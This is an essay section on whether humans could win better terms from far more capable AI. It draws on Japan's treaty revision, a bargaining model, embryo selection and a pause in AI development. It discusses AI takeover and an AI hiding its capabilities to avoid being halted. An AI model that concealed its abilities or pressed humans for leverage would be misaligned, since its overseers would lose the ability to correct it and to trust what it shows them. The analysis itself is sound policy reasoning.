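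## Whether humans could gain a similar exit from an unequal relationship with AI

Suppose AI systems ran most of the world's production, outperformed people at every kind of work, and left humans a fixed share of resources that they could not renegotiate. Humans might accept these terms because refusing would be worse, as Siam's ministers did with the Bowring Treaty. Could humans later win better terms by becoming more capable, as people often say Japan did?

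The comparison with Japan comes from the history above. Aydin Mohseni does not mention Japan or human enhancement (raising human abilities by biological or technical means) in the main economic model below. The comparison is also weaker because the British and the Japanese had much the same natural abilities, so Japan only had to learn what other people already knew. Humans facing far more capable AI might have to change what a person is able to learn.

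### When humans could insist on good terms

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models humans and AI as two parties dividing one stock of resources. The AI has goals only in the sense that it acts as if it pursued them. Bargaining guarantees humans no more than they would have if the talks failed, which may be less than they had before AI existed. Similarly, a state that signs a treaty under threat may do better than it would in a war and still be worse off than if the warships had never come.

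In the model, human welfare depends on the share of resources that humans hold, x, and on how productive those resources are in human hands, s:

welfare = 1 − e^(−s × x)

Before AI, humans hold all resources and the productivity of those resources, s, is 1, so human welfare is about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, humans get the same welfare from a tenth of them. In general, humans need a share of 1/s to be as well off as before.

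An AI that places no value on human welfare will leave them that share only if they have leverage, meaning something they can withhold from it, or make it suffer, if there is no agreement. Mohseni measures both kinds as fractions of what the AI could produce with all the resources. Humans can do as well as before only if:

output the AI loses without human help + cost humans can impose > 1/s

Suppose s, the percentage of resources left to humans, is 10. An AI that would lose 15 per cent of its output without humans can gain by leaving them this share. If it would lose only 4 per cent, it gains only if humans could also reduce its output by more than a further 6 per cent, for example by cutting off its electricity. Once the AI needs nothing from humans, they must be able to reduce its output by more than 10 per cent.

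That becomes harder as AI grows, even if humans lose none of their strength. Suppose humans can destroy 20 units of output when the AI could produce 100. They can threaten 20 per cent of its potential output, twice what they need to secure their tenth. If its potential output grows to 1,000, those 20 units are only 2 per cent of it, and humans would have to threaten more than five times as much damage.

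Human leverage makes good terms possible but does not guarantee them, because an AI with enough bargaining power could give humans only what keeps them working. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. The AI's need for humans was great enough to allow good terms in 62 per cent of them, but humans got good terms in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

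Enhancement might make people more useful to the AI or better able to harm its interests. It might also help them make better use of the resources they have. If enhancement doubled s from 10 to 20, humans would need only 5 per cent of the resources. But an indifferent AI that neither needed nor feared humans would have no reason to leave them even that share.

### What enhancement offers so far

Companies already sell embryo selection. A clinic fertilises several eggs, a company analyses each embryo's DNA, and the parents choose which to implant. Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, advertises screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predictions of traits including intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus's model projects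 a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos.

The likely gain is smaller than that. If 14.3 points is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, parents who choose the top embryo would gain about half of it, or 7 points, over parents who choose at random. With five embryos, they would gain about 5 points. These figures are also predictions from DNA, not test results from grown children.

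Professional organisations have called the promises of embryo selection companies premature and reckless, and scientists are divided, according to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026). *Embryo testing* (Ilic, 2026) says the technology can reveal more about embryos than is clinically useful.

Even if the predictions are right, selection would change the population slowly. Suppose 100,000 selected children are born each year and each gains the full 7 points. About 1 in 180 of them would have an IQ above 145, instead of about 1 in 740, which adds roughly 430 such people a year. Of the about 130 million children born worldwide each year, about 175,000 would reach that level without selection.

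Gene editing could in principle do more, because it is not limited to variants the parents carry. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most with tiny effects, so changing a few would achieve little, and each extra edit adds a risk of error. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the births of the first known gene-edited babies, whose edits were meant to protect them from HIV. D'Agostino (2026) says in *Optimized Offspring* that the effects of embryo editing on the species remain unclear.

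Brain implants would avoid the wait for children to grow up, since surgeons can put them in adults. The main devices so far help people with paralysis control a cursor or produce speech. They restore abilities healthy people already have, and improving a healthy person's reasoning is much harder.

### Twenty-five years to raise a researcher

A child whose parents select an embryo today will be 25 in about 2052. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how fast AI is moving in the meantime. Staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

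METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

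This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with enhancement. By 2052, AI would make more than fifty years' worth of progress at twice the earlier pace, and about 28 years' worth at 1.1 times that pace. Nobody knows whether any such pace can last that long. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that the best language models went from barely coherent in 2019 to outscoring PhD-level experts on difficult science questions by 2025, which is less time than a selected child would need to finish primary school.

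Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. They also observe that humans are hard to speed up. If technology advanced ten times as fast while people thought at their usual speed, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

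AI could also speed up research on human enhancement, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the smallest gains in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development. Even if an AI could design an embryo edit quickly, it would take about twenty years to find out whether the embryo had grown into a more capable adult.

### Japan's conditions applied to humans

Japan could copy the knowledge it needed, buy from willing and competing sellers, and take decades to catch up with a slow-growing leader. It also had a government that could enforce reforms across the country.

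Humans could copy part of what an AI knows by studying a proof or drug design it produces and teaching it to others, as Japanese engineers studied British manuals. They cannot copy the AI's other advantages in the same way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions an AI's ability to run many copies of itself in parallel and pass information between them very quickly.

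There are willing sellers today because several companies compete to sell access to their models. This could change if the AI became the other party to the bargain, since it might have good reason not to teach humans how to resist it. Competition might also be weaker than one would expect from the number of systems, as Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or several AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party.

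Of the conditions that helped Japan revise its treaties, the one humans most clearly lack is time to catch up. Japan had 26 years between the fall of the shogunate and the treaty of 1894, about as long as humans would need to raise a single generation of selected children. Japan was also growing faster than Britain from the 1890s, whereas AI would improve faster than humans, so the gap would widen while humans tried to close it.

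Governments would probably need to offer enhancement to everyone for it to reach a useful scale, but at present private demand drives it. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that companies such as Herasight press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life, and D'Agostino writes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Parents who want their child to do better than other children might strengthen humanity's bargaining position without intending to.

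Unequal access would matter because leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays as well off as before, without any goodwill from the AI, until the AI can produce 92 per cent of its output without human help. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them a great deal by the time it can produce half. The difference comes from his assumption that the rest of the population bargains from a weaker position, which seems realistic. An enhanced minority might win good terms only for itself, and Japan's treatment of Korea gives reason to doubt that it would help everyone else.

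### Learning from AI or depending on it

People can also become more capable by using AI tools, which is much faster than waiting for a new generation. Whether this narrows the gap with AI depends on what they can still do without the tools. In Meiji Japan, foreign engineers trained the graduates who replaced them, whereas Robert Hart's customs service in China kept foreigners in charge.

An AI tutor that teaches a chemist to design molecules is like the foreign engineers, while an AI that designs molecules no chemist can understand is more like Hart's customs service. Both make people more productive, so in Mohseni's model both reduce the share of resources that humans need. But the second AI also increases what humans would lose if cooperation broke down, which weakens their bargaining position.

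The same company can learn from AI and become dependent on it. A programmer may learn a new language from an AI and also come to rely on it for code that nobody on the team has read. Competition rewards the quicker method, which will often be letting the AI do the work.

AI tools have a further disadvantage as a way of catching up, because they also help the side that is ahead. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. The people there have become more productive at building more capable AI.

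### The case for enhancement during a pause

Advocates of enhancement can make their case without showing that humans could match AI. Japan recovered its jurisdiction while it was still far poorer than Britain. Humans might likewise need only a few exceptional researchers who could solve alignment, the problem of making an AI value human welfare. In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares enough about people will leave them a good share even if they have no leverage.

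It may have to care a great deal. In the model, the AI divides its concern between human welfare, with weight α, and its own goal, with weight 1 − α. Call the AI's capability κ, the amount of its goal it can achieve with all the resources. Once it no longer needs humans, they can be as well off as before only if α is at least:

(κ/s) / (κ/s + 0.63)

With s at 10 and κ at 100, the requirement is about 0.94. If κ rises to 1,000 and s stays at 10, it is about 0.994. The numbers depend on the units, but the requirement approaches perfect alignment if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing faster than people's. If ordinary researchers cannot meet such a strict requirement, there is a reasonable argument for producing better researchers.

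If governments paused AI development for thirty years, children selected in the next few years could finish their training before more capable systems arrived. Enhanced researchers could then improve the methods of enhancement, and a longer pause would allow a second generation. Mohseni's analysis of the transition offers some support for a pause, since humans do better to halt AI if they expect its later power to leave them with worse terms than they have now.

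Humans would need to know when to halt an AI, and the AI might hide the information they need. Mohseni shows that if humans halt any AI they know to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by hiding its abilities, whether or not it is aligned. Mohseni therefore advises against making a halt depend only on capability. Capabilities are difficult to measure even without concealment, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that those relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

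A pause in AI development is a way to avoid an unequal relationship with AI, but it would be much harder to use as a way out of one. Humans who already lived on an AI's terms would need its consent to stop it from improving. Japan got no such concession from Britain, which kept building warships while Japan caught up.

Any coalition that could enforce a thirty-year halt on every country and company would already have enormous leverage, and it could use the time to have its existing researchers work on alignment. Thirty years of ordinary research might still fail, so enhancement is a plausible use of a pause, but the pause would still be necessary.

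### Restraint without punishment

An AI might treat humans tolerably even if they could not punish it. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers an AI that cares nothing for people, wants what they produce and is too strong for any government to punish. The paper gives three reasons why such an AI might still not take everything.

Competition between AIs could give humans a similar exit. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI has a reason to take less from them. Siam similarly benefited from lying between Britain and France, though it lost land to both.

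An AI without rivals might also hold back to protect its future income. Suppose that seizing everything brings it 100 this year but only 10 in each later year, because people stop producing more than they need. A moderate tax brings it 40 every year. Let δ be the value the AI places on a unit of output next year compared with one now. It will prefer the tax if:

δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40

This holds when δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

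The third reason applies to an AI that has only one chance to take what people have. People could produce just enough to live on until the AI paid them in advance for more, since it cannot steal goods that do not exist yet. Thompson takes this idea from research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

Thompson's argument is a good answer to the claim that a powerful, indifferent AI would necessarily destroy people, but it offers much less hope of an exit. Under the tax, humans hand over part of their output each year and get nothing back. Thompson says the same reasoning covers enslavement, where a patient owner would provide food, health care and education if these raised output. People could survive on such terms indefinitely without ever being able to change them.

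All three reasons also require the AI to want human output. Thompson suggests that humans might pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm it causes, and argues that greater harm gives them a greater incentive to find a way. But they would still need to own something the AI wanted. Horses remained useful for many kinds of work after tractors and motor vehicles appeared, yet the United States lost most of its horses and mules, as Mohseni points out.

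Bengio and colleagues argue that agreements between people usually work because neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. They think an AI intent on its own survival would probably keep a deal with humans only until it could take over. But weaker parties can sometimes do better than this. Siam and China, for example, recovered their jurisdiction even though neither could have defeated the treaty powers.

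However, those powers gave up little that they badly needed. Britain could close its courts in Bangkok and keep trading there. Humans would need land, food and energy, and an AI with an open-ended goal could use all of these itself. If its goal were limited, it might lose very little by leaving humans enough, and Siam's experience would be a better guide. Mohseni accepts that an AI which could get everything it wanted without taking what humans have might leave them alone.

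### Agreeing terms early

The most useful precedent may be the right to end a treaty by giving notice. Japan and Siam obtained this right years before they used it, while the treaty powers still wanted something from them. Mohseni similarly recommends binding AI to future terms while humans can still halt its development, because any terms humans negotiate later will reflect AI's greater power.

Someone must enforce the agreement. Mohseni argues that once humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer can only be another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself. Relying on another AI means depending on how much it cares about humans, and a built-in constraint is a form of alignment. Even without a court to compel it, Britain had reason to respect Japan's right to end the 1894 treaty because it wanted to keep its trade and its alliance with Japan. An AI that wanted nothing from humans would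 have no such reason to keep its word unless its developers had given it one.
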